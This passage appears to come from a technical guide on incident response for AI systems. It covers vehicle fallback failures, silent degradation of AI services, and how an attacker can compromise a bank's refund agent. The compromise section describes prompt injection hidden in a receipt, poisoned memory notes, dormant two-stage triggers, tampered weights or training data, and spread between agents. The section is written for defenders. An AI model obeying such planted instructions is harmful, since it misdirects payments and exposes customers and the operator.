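The second requirement means a vehicle has to be fail-operational long enough to become fail-safe. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach its stopping place.

Where the vehicle should stop is harder to specify. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, suggests that a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault could stop on the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor could stop immediately. *J3016* also lets the condition vary with the failure and the surroundings, and allows the vehicle to stop in its current path.

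In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this flexibility makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop the system can manage, every system that can stop reaches it, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 disappears. Smith would separate the "attainable" condition from the "expected" one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the state of the automated system. If a broken driveshaft strands a car in its lane, the two are the same. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the automated system has failed. Smith accepts the objection that engineers would have to decide where the automated system ends and the rest of the car begins.

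The EU regulation, as adopted in 2022, comes closer to setting a minimum. The vehicle must stop in the safest place that the traffic and road allow, and may leave only after confirmation that the cause is gone. Worldwide rules may be looser. A UN forum approved the first worldwide rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in lane among the possible end states and notes that the requirements do not specify one. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a submission on the reporting rules, says that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in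 an unsafe place.

### When the move to safety causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, based on two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The reports contain many redactions, and Koopman recommends assuming that they present Cruise in the best possible light.

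| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classified the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | A front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggered a degraded mode, and the car began to slow |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

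The car was manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on the type of collision, including where the impact occurred. It had classified this one as a side collision, so it chose to pull over.

The kerb would probably have been a safe fallback place to stop on most nights, but the car had already stopped, and any movement was dangerous while a person lay beneath it. The design specified a safe destination without ensuring that the car could reach it safely. It also relied on the car's perception of the collision when that perception was least reliable, since the pedestrian was largely hidden from its laser sensors.

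Another degraded mode limited the harm by stopping the car when a wheel slipped. Without that stop, the car might have travelled up to 100 feet. The mode worked without a correct account of the accident because it only had to detect that the car was not moving properly.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including underneath it. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman's later *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise had a reason to clear the road quickly, since its stranded cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. Koopman suggests this pressure may have shaped the design, but doesn't show that it did.

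The engineering investigation identified no hardware or software failure, so an alarm for broken parts would not have helped here either. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same circumstances. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

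Switching modes could also cause harm. Suppose the bank switches from its agent to its rules engine while 40 refunds are awaiting confirmation. The engine finds 40 valid claims with no completed payment and pays them all again. The specification should therefore cover the switch, in this case by requiring the bank to hold those claims until staff have checked the ledger. Software outside the agent should make the switch, because a model that has misread the situation may also choose the wrong fallback.

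### When everyone needs the fallback at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed replies. A Waymo director later testified at a city hearing that the cars had performed well early on but that the checks had overloaded the system as the evening continued, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

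More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told state regulators its cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances". Even if that is accurate, the number of instances is a poor measure of the harm from a delayed ambulance. Dividing the 1,500 stalls by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because the stalls are a count of vehicles and the crossings are a count of signals.

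Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car on a quiet street, but it was not a safe state for hundreds of cars in streets that fire engines needed. In Fortune (2025), Koopman said the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right about the individual cars, but the AI system includes the remote checks, which did not return answers in time.

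It is also unclear whether the stalled cars were in a minimal risk condition. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A car waiting for remote staff to answer has neither continued its trip nor finished its fallback. Designers can prevent indefinite waiting by giving every wait a time limit and specifying what the car does when it expires. That action must not depend on the same remote staff, or on a phone network that the power cut may also have disabled.

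Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was a planned reduction for the whole fleet, and it would have helped more if it had come earlier. The company has since been giving its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the checks Waymo had added as a precaution. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

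The power cut both created the need for the fallback and overwhelmed it, and the bank's human-approval mode has the same weakness. When the bank declares its agent "suspected", refunds are already running at more than twice their usual level, so reviewers start with that load. Suppose they can approve 30 refunds an hour and a billing mistake brings in 100 requests an hour. After three hours, 210 customers are waiting, and the next will wait seven hours. The bank should arrange enough trained staff and set a maximum queue for this mode. If the queue exceeds that limit, the rules engine could pay the simple claims that match a mistaken charge on the ledger, while the agent gives everyone else a realistic time for a reply.

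## Degradation that nobody has announced

When the bank moves refunds to human staff, everyone involved knows the service is reduced, because somebody decided to reduce it. In silent degradation, the quality of the agent's outputs falls without any such decision, while the service keeps answering and its availability measures look normal. The declared state stays "normal", so nobody takes the actions attached to "degraded", and customers are often the first to notice.

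### Grey failure

Cloud engineers have dealt with a similar problem for years. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure that had severe network trouble, for example because of a driver bug. The health checker received a regular signal, or heartbeat, from each machine through the physical computer hosting it. Because this check never used the broken connection, it recorded the machines as healthy until a customer complained.

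Huang and colleagues define grey failure by comparing two views of a system. An "app" is any person or program that uses the system, and an "observer" is the part of the system that checks its health. A grey failure occurs when the system appears unhealthy to at least one app but healthy to the observer. They call this mismatch differential observability.

| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds it unhealthy |
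|---|---|---|
| **User finds it healthy** | Normal service, perhaps with a latent fault | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| **User finds it unhealthy** | Grey failure | Recognised failure, such as a crash |

If a program tests the bank's agent by sending "hello" every minute and logging whether a reply arrives within two seconds, the agent could misquote every fee and still pass.

In cloud systems, a grey failure often eventually becomes an obvious one. For example, a program that leaks memory slows down for some users and eventually crashes, and the health checker detects the crash. An AI agent that works from last year's fee list will not crash as a result, so the bank cannot count on even a late alarm.

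The usual remedies for crashes can make a grey failure worse. In one Azure incident, a storage server was short of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that assigned data to servers, so the software kept sending it data and the server kept crashing and restarting. When a failure detector eventually removed the server, the extra load brought down other servers in turn.

Redundancy can also spread the damage, because software routes requests around a crashed component but keeps using one that is faulty but still running. Suppose the bank runs ten copies of its model, one of them faulty, and each conversation makes 12 calls to copies chosen at random. The chance that a conversation reaches the faulty copy at least once is 1 − (9/10)¹², or about 72%, even though only a tenth of all calls go to it.

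### Why AI services are prone to it

Most monitoring tools count a request as successful if the web server returns a normal status code, which doesn't show whether the answer is right. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, attributes many silent failures to this mismatch. Engineers have decades of conventions for monitoring distributed systems, but none for checking that the content of a model's conversation still makes sense. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes operational monitoring, which covers whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which covers whether the system still works as intended. A bank can have good operational monitoring and almost no functionality monitoring.

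A language model can also turn an error into something that reads like a good answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and runs. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page among the agent's source material. The model wrote this up as an industry analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agent delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls such behaviour "fail-plausible".

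People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures Wu studied, taking between 13 hours and 60 days to do so. The system's 4,286 unit tests kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu studied only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often such checks work. The monitors had silent faults too. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months, and now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each alarm goes off.

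It is hard to say how common silent failures are across the industry. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but the sample is small, and incidents that reach a court or a regulator are unlikely to be typical. The paper's distinction between two kinds of blindness is more useful to the bank. In the first, a known monitor would detect the failure but nobody has installed it, as when the bank never compares refunds with the ledger. In the second, no signal inside the system would reveal the failure, so the bank needs an outside reference, such as a person who reads a sample of conversations.

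### Five causes and their signs

**Changed inputs.** Customers may start asking for things the agent handles badly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually moves into a new customer segment. The model scores every application on time, but its scores suit the new applicants less and less. The refund agent could have this problem if the bank bought a smaller bank whose statements label fees differently. The operator would see the mix of questions shift, while accuracy on the old kinds of question held steady.

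People can also change how they use a system. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. In a growing share of sessions, the software replaced a long conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell as these summaries accumulated.

**The right answer changes.** Suppose the bank abolishes its $12 fee for paper statements on 1 June and nobody updates the policy page that the agent reads. Customers ask the same questions and get the same replies, so neither the inputs nor the outputs look unusual. The agent would even get a perfect score on the bank's test set if the answer key dated from May. The operator might see more complaints or more staff reversals of the agent's decisions, but the only reliable check is to compare recent answers with the current rules. Bajaj classes a stale document index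 as a fault in how the model connects to the rest of the system. This classification helps responders because retraining the model would not fix a stale index.

**A supplier's unannounced change** is easier to date, because the bank would see a sudden shift on a day when its own staff had changed nothing. If the bank rents its model, the supplier may alter the model or its settings without notice. The bank can look for such shifts by sending the same few hundred questions every day and scoring the replies. A single different reply is weak evidence of a change, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has been altered.

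**Faults in serving software** leave the model unchanged, but the programs that run it send requests to the wrong place or mangle the output. Quality may vary with the server, the hour or the length of the conversation, and the same prompt may work on a second attempt. Tibo traced reports of Codex switching languages mid-sentence to a bug of this kind, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

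**Silent hardware corruption** occurs when a processor computes a wrong number without reporting an error. Bad answers would then cluster on one machine and disappear when the same request ran on another. This is harder to catch than slow hardware because a wrong number can arrive on time. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of slow hardware, in which components kept running well below their expected speed. OpenAI's team ran the same tests on each type of hardware behind Codex, found slight performance problems on some older machines and removed those machines, though Tibo does not say whether corruption was the reason. A bank that rents its model usually cannot see which machine answered, so it would have to rely on the supplier to compare machines.

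Poisoning by an attacker can produce many of the same signs.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

The most detailed public account of silent degradation is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The postmortem describes three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

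| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August until a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | A wrong setting made very unlikely words likely, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | None |
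| Compiler | The software that selects the next word sometimes lost the likeliest candidate | From late August: Haiku 3.5 until 4 September, Opus 3 until 12 September, and possibly Sonnet 4 | None |

The starting figure of 0.8% understates how many people the routing bug reached. A routine change to traffic balancing on 29 August sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to follow the first, so some users had bad service repeatedly while others had none. Customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon or Google were less affected. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A bank's exposure therefore depended on where it bought the model.

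The compiler bug was a dormant fault that a repair activated. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely words, which gave wrong results only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms could change when an engineer turned on debugging tools.

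Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests probably also made the decline harder to detect. If Anthropic had sent a 500-question test through the faulty routing in mid-August, only about four questions would have reached the wrong servers, too few to change the score noticeably. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems.

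User reports were no clearer, because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and the complaints contradicted one another. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change because the change was routine. The company could reasonably have declared the service degraded that day, before it knew the cause. Doing so would have given staff a reason to list every recent change, including routine ones.

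Customers also had to wait for usable figures. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from early September that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be accurate for the month as a whole, but a bank could not have used it to decide whether to recheck its August conversations. The list of affected models was still growing on 12 September, when the status page *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3.

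### Complaints in 2026

Claude Code had another bout of complaints in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the screen seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have deleted old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. The fix came on 10 April.
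- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt the quality of code. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The company's own staff had trouble reproducing the problems. Two unrelated experiments obscured the deletion bug inside the company, and some employees used a different build from the public one. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, and a 3% drop appeared only in one of a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation. Differential observability can evidently arise between a company's employees and its customers even when both seem to use the same product.

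Before this account appeared, users and the company had argued over whether anything was wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that AMD's Stella Laurenzo analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had reasoned less deeply since the start of the year. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, attributed the recent changes mainly to product choices, including one that made the model's reasoning less visible without affecting how the model worked. The investigation partly supported the users' complaints, but the earliest change it identified dates from March and cannot explain a decline that began in January. Laurenzo's measure may have picked up something else, or the company's list of changes may be incomplete.

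The lower reasoning setting is a useful test for a definition, because the company chose it deliberately and explained it inside the product. Anthropic maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models, and calls this change "the wrong tradeoff". A responder at the bank doesn't need to decide whether that is fair. If the agent's answers fall below what its specification allows, the agent is degraded, whatever the supplier intended. (A bank whose agent called the model directly would have escaped all three changes, which did not touch that route.)

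Complaints do not always lead to a clear cause. OpenAI assigned a team to Codex full-time for a week, removed more than 60 optional software settings to narrow the search, and triaged over 100 user reports a day. Tibo concluded that the reports came from several small faults combined with changes in how people used the tool, not from one large fault. The bank should therefore be able to lift a declaration of degradation even if it has not traced the problem to a single root cause.

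Suppliers now post notices about the quality of answers as well as about outages, but the notices contain little detail. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a page from the status-tracking service Pingoru, reproduces updates from 15 to 17 May but records the incident as starting and ending in the same minute. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) lists an August incident as minor, although the model intermittently returned malformed or unexpected responses for about ten and a half hours. A bank that imported Pingoru's record into its own incident log could end up with a duration of zero for a problem that lasted more than a day.

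### Setting a tolerance for wrong answers

UK financial regulators require firms to decide in advance the most disruption they can accept to each important service. This limit is called an impact tolerance, and firms commonly express it as a length of time. Shelby argues that such a tolerance misses the typical failure of an AI system. In his example, a credit-scoring model never goes down, so the firm records no breach, although the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". He also says that AI makes grey failure the normal case. He offers no count to support that claim, but his argument about tolerances doesn't depend on it.

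Shelby proposes extending the tolerance to correctness and defining in advance how bad the outputs must be before the firm treats the service as failed. The firm then needs to monitor changes in its inputs, check outputs against cases with known answers, and switch to a fallback when correctness drops below the chosen level. His practical test is whether the firm can detect the failure before its regulator or customers do.

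He does not say what the level should be. The bank could start from the outage it already tolerates. Suppose it accepts two hours without the agent. At 5,000 conversations over a twelve-hour day, that would leave about 830 customers unanswered. If accuracy slips from 99.5% to 98%, the agent gives 100 wrong answers a day instead of 25, and the extra 75 a day add up to 830 in about eleven days. If a wrong answer is at least as harmful as no answer, the bank should treat the service as failed by then at the latest. A decline that lasted 30 days, as the routing bug did, would produce 2,250 extra wrong answers without counting as any outage time.

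One level will not suit everything the agent does. Bajaj proposes separate failure budgets for decision-critical, customer-facing, internal and experimental uses. For the refund agent, explaining a fee is customer-facing, while paying out money is closer to decision-critical. The bank could tolerate one wrong explanation in 100 but stop refunds after a handful of unexplained payments.

Shelby acknowledges that drift is much harder to monitor when a firm reaches a model only through a supplier's interface, because the firm cannot see inside the model and the version may change without notice. He leaves open how firms and suppliers should divide responsibility for this monitoring, and points to work by UK authorities on the question. The difficulty affects diagnosis more than declaration, at least for the bank. It can establish that the service is below tolerance by comparing each refund with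 its own ledger, whoever runs the model, but it may need the supplier's logs to find out why. Shelby's caveat is more serious where the bank learns the right answer only months later, as a lender does when a borrower defaults, because it then has neither access to the model's internals nor a quick way to check its outputs.

### When the average hides a group

A fall in the agent's overall accuracy from 99.5% to 98.5% could affect customers in very different ways.

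| Who bears the fall | Their accuracy afterwards | Their wrong answers in a day |
|---|---|---|
| All customers equally | 98.5% | 75 of 5,000 |
| The 10% with business accounts | About 89.5% | 52 of 500 |
| The 1% who write in Portuguese | 0% | 50 of 50 |

The service for Portuguese speakers has failed by any reasonable definition, while the agent as a whole looks only slightly degraded. An alarm set at one wrong answer in 100 would go off here. But if the group were half as large, all 25 of its daily conversations could go wrong without triggering the alarm, because the overall error rate would still be just under 1%.

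The bank should therefore assign a state to each service and group of customers that it can handle separately. It could declare the agent failed for customers who use Portuguese, send them to staff who speak the language, and keep the agent running for everyone else. The bank could arguably call the whole agent failed if it has promised the service to all its customers and cannot offer the affected group another way to get it, as with deaf customers who rely on the chat because they can't telephone. That decision depends on what the bank owes the group and has little to do with the group's size.

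Huang and colleagues' definition of grey failure requires only one app to experience a problem. Read literally, it would put the refund agent in permanent grey failure, because 25 customers get a wrong answer even on a good day. The bank has to set a minimum number of errors and decide in advance which groups to check. Otherwise, anyone who searches the records long enough will find a small group that had many errors on one day by chance.

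Small groups also produce little evidence. At normal accuracy, the Portuguese speakers would get one wrong answer every four days. Total failure would be obvious within a couple of hours if somebody checked their conversations, but a fall in accuracy to 95% would add only about two errors a day. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of production incidents, recommends thresholds that adapt to the amount of traffic, so that rarely used parts of a service don't degrade unnoticed. The bank could also have staff review every conversation in its smallest groups, which is practical at 50 a day.

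Some affected groups share only the technical route their requests took. The people whose messages were repeatedly sent to the wrong servers in August 2025 did not share a language or an account type, so a breakdown by customer characteristics would probably have missed them. The bank should also compare results by server, model version and tool where it can identify them. A supplier's published figures cannot replace this comparison, because they may combine results from many customers and systems. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) includes a warning that the company reports availability in aggregate, across all tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' experience may differ.

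An average can even improve while results get worse for one group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing ability after putting most of its effort into reasoning and coding, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. If the bank's agent used such a model, it might calculate refunds more accurately but explain them less clearly. A single score combining accuracy and clarity could then rise while customers who struggle with financial language stopped understanding the replies.

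## Compromise by an attacker

A policy page planted by an attacker can lower the agent's accuracy by the same amount as an out-of-date one. But the attacker may also be watching the results and may have tampered with other parts of the system. Responders therefore have to judge whether the system is compromised separately from how well the agent is working.

### Definitions that do not require a malfunction

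Nelson and colleagues take their definition of a cybersecurity incident from the US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. A violation or imminent threat of violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules also counts. The refund agent loses confidentiality when a stranger can read account data, integrity when an outsider can change the refund rules, and availability when customers cannot reach it.

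The word "jeopardizes" means that information only has to be in danger for an event to count as an incident. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker obtains administrative credentials at a software provider, which puts its customers' data at risk. By the same reasoning, the copying of the payment key counts as an incident even though the key was not used.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is an industry partnership run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its January 2025 playbook adapts the definition to AI, and Raunak and Cihon use that version as a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. The adapted definition keeps the wording about actual or imminent jeopardy and applies it to the AI system, any other system that the AI system enables or creates, and the information stored on any of them. If the agent wrote a program to sort refund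 claims and an attacker altered that program, the bank would have an AI cybersecurity incident even if nobody had tampered with the agent itself.

Neither version requires visible malfunction or loss. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) requires an AI security incident both to affect confidentiality, integrity or availability and to lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property. This is a sensible filter for a database of past incidents, which is the taxonomy's intended use. But a responder who applied it to the unused key would have to wait for the first theft before calling it a security incident.

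These definitions describe events, but responders also have to declare what state the system is in, and an incident can occur without the system being compromised. If an attacker floods the agent with requests until it stops answering, the bank has a cybersecurity incident and a failed service, but the attacker has not gained access to any part of the agent, altered it or directed it. The bank needs to filter traffic, but it has nothing to remove or repair in the agent. It is harder to classify an attack that copies a model's abilities by sending it thousands of carefully chosen questions. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that such an attacker uses the system exactly as its designers intended, only on a larger scale. The developer may have lost a trade secret, but the bank can still trust the refunds the agent issues.

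### Layers of compromise

"The agent is compromised" is too vague to act on, because an attacker can enter at several layers.

| Layer | What the attacker has done | How far it reaches | How long it lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session context | Put instructions into one conversation | That conversation and anything it changes | Until the conversation ends | The text in the prompt log, followed by an action the customer did not request |
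| Memory | Planted a note that the agent will read later | One customer, or all of them if they share a store | Until staff remove the note | A note that matches no genuine conversation |
| Retrieval sources | Added or edited a page that the agent looks up | Every customer whose question brings up the page | Until staff restore the page and its index | Edit history and records of which pages the agent read |
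| Tools and credentials | Altered a tool or copied a key | Everything the tool or key can reach | Until staff replace the tool or revoke the key | Payments with no matching request from the agent |
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Edited or swapped the model file | Every copy made from that file | Until staff replace the file | A mismatch with the developer's release record |
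| Training data | Planted examples before training | Every copy of the model, at every customer of the supplier | Possibly through later training | Planted examples in the data, or a phrase that reliably changes the model's behaviour |
| Hosting | Taken over machines or accounts that run the agent | Everything on them, including logs | Until staff rebuild the machines and replace the keys they held | Network or cloud records kept elsewhere |

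How far a compromise spreads depends largely on how the bank designed the system. A false note in the agent's memory affects one customer if each has a separate store, but could affect 5,000 conversations a day if all customers share one. Likewise, if the agent's payment key also opens the mortgage system, an attacker who copies the key from the refund service can get into the mortgage system too. Saul recommends documenting in advance what each such identity can reach, how it normally behaves and how to revoke it.

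Whether an attacker's instructions persist depends on where they are stored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calls an implant durable if it survives clearing the current context. A malicious instruction in one conversation is normally temporary, but it becomes durable when the agent saves it to memory, includes it in a summary that later sessions load, or copies it into a start-up file.

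An attack can also come in two stages. One message plants a conditional rule in the system's memory, and another, perhaps months later and from a different person, activates it. If the attack triggers refunds and responders trace them to an email from that morning, deleting the email would leave the rule in place, and so would replacing the model. As of early August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that combined a dormant rule of this kind with large-scale destruction, although researchers had demonstrated the steps separately.

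Agents that exchange messages can extend the reach further. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated. Before staff remove it, each compromised agent passes the problem on to this many others, on average:

| From | To connected agents | To isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| A connected agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| An isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

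The attack would die out within either group alone, because each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other agent in its own group on average, but the groups also reinfect each other. When both within-group rates are below 1, the attack still tends to grow if the product of the two cross-group rates exceeds the product of the amounts by which the within-group rates fall short of 1. Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, and the number of newly compromised agents eventually grows by about 9% a round. A bank whose refund agent and complaints agent read each other's notes would get a falsely reassuring result if it tested each agent alone.

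Responders who find one compromised part should therefore look for others. Nelson and colleagues recommend searching for signs of persistence on other potential targets as well as those known to be affected. They warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely elsewhere.

### How much a prompt injection compromises

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to read a shop's receipt, and text hidden in the receipt makes the agent refund $400 for a $40 fee. Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection among their examples of AI cybersecurity incidents, so the bank has an incident to declare. It still has to decide whether the attacker compromised the whole system, the session or only that output.

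The argument for calling only the output compromised is that the agent's weights, prompts and tools have not changed, and the next customer gets the correct refund. A forged cheque can likewise deceive a bank teller without giving the forger control of the teller. On this view, staff should reverse the refund, block the receipt and leave the agent running. That is enough if the agent read the receipt in a single isolated request. In a conversation, however, the model usually processes the earlier text again for each new reply, so the instruction hidden in the receipt may still affect the agent after staff have reversed the refund.

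If the bank classifies the session as compromised, it should treat everything the agent did after reading the receipt as suspect, including its answers to innocent questions. The bank would end the conversation, hold any payments the agent started and keep the full record. The customer may be a victim too, since the shop could have written the text in the receipt, so staff should serve them in a new session without it.

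There are also reasons to call the whole system compromised. The agent issues refunds with the bank's own payment key, which covers every account, and an outsider directed the use of that key for a few seconds. The JCDC definition also covers other systems that the agent enables, which could include the payment system. The attack would probably work again with another receipt.

The last reason shows that the agent has a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone could exploit, but so does every agent that reads outside text. If every successful injection put the whole system in the compromised state, anyone who managed one could make the bank close its refund service. The bank can respond to the vulnerability directly by stopping the agent from issuing refunds in any conversation that contains an uploaded document.

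The session is the best starting point, because it is the smallest unit the bank can isolate without assuming that the hidden text stopped working. The bank should then widen the declaration according to what the session touched:

- If it wrote to memory, staff should treat what it wrote as compromised and check who has read it since.
- If the instruction came from a shared page, the page is compromised, and so is every session in which the agent followed it.
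- If it sent messages to other agents, those agents are suspected until staff have checked what they did with them.
- If it exposed a key, the bank should revoke the key, which may interrupt other services that use it.

This approach relies on logs. If the bank cannot tell what the session wrote, it should declare the affected stores suspected and stop the agent from reading them. An agent that can write only to its own conversation is much easier to contain than one with a shared memory, even if both are equally easy to trick.

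The bank also has to separate injection from ordinary fraud. A customer who falsely claims to have paid a fee twice has lied, and an agent that believes the claim is applying its rules to false information. If the customer's text makes the agent ignore its rule to check the ledger, the customer has begun to direct the agent. Some cases fall between the two, such as a customer who argues for an hour until the agent makes an exception. The bank can settle most of these by asking whether a human clerk with the same instructions would have been allowed to make that exception.

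### Suspected and confirmed compromise

Staff declare a compromise suspected when an attacker's involvement would explain the evidence and they have not yet established an innocent explanation. They declare it confirmed when evidence shows that an attacker accessed, altered or directed a particular part of the system. Both declarations should name the part. For example, the bank might confirm that a thief has its payment key but only suspect that the machine that stored it was compromised.

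| Finding | An innocent explanation | What would confirm compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Odd refunds cluster in new accounts | The bank charged all new customers a fee by mistake | Hidden instructions in those conversations |
| The ledger shows payments that the agent did not request | The agent's log lost some entries | Use of the key from a machine outside the bank's control |
| The model file differs from the release record | An engineer installed a newer version without recording it | A login by an intruder, followed by the replacement of the file |
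| A policy page contains a false rule | An employee made a mistake | An edit from an account that its owner was not using |

Strange output alone will rarely confirm a compromise, because it can look like normal drift, as Legal 500 notes. An attacker could also have poisoned the training data weeks or months before anyone noticed odd behaviour, so the investigation may have to go back that far. The number of refunds that look wrong, for example, can justify suspicion, but how strongly depends partly on how often the same pattern appears without an attacker.

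While the bank only suspects a compromise, it can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a data source. Some stronger actions, such as replacing a payment key, are also worth taking early. Replacing the key may cause a few minutes of downtime if the bank has practised doing it, but leaving a stolen key active could do far more harm.

The disadvantage of acting quickly is that an attacker whose key stops working knows that the bank has noticed. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to balance the need to recover against the need to observe the attacker or investigate further. For the refund agent, the balance will usually favour stopping the payments, and the bank can still keep copies of the logs. The bank might reasonably watch for longer if the attacker has only planted a page that a filter already stops the agent from reading.

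An unsuccessful search does not prove that the agent is clean. Staff may have looked in the wrong layer, or the evidence may never have existed. If they find no instruction and no intruder, they should also consider whether the agent took an unauthorised action without an attacker directing it. The bank should record which parts it checked, so that nobody reads "no evidence of compromise" as a stronger finding than the search supports.

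### What integrity checks can show

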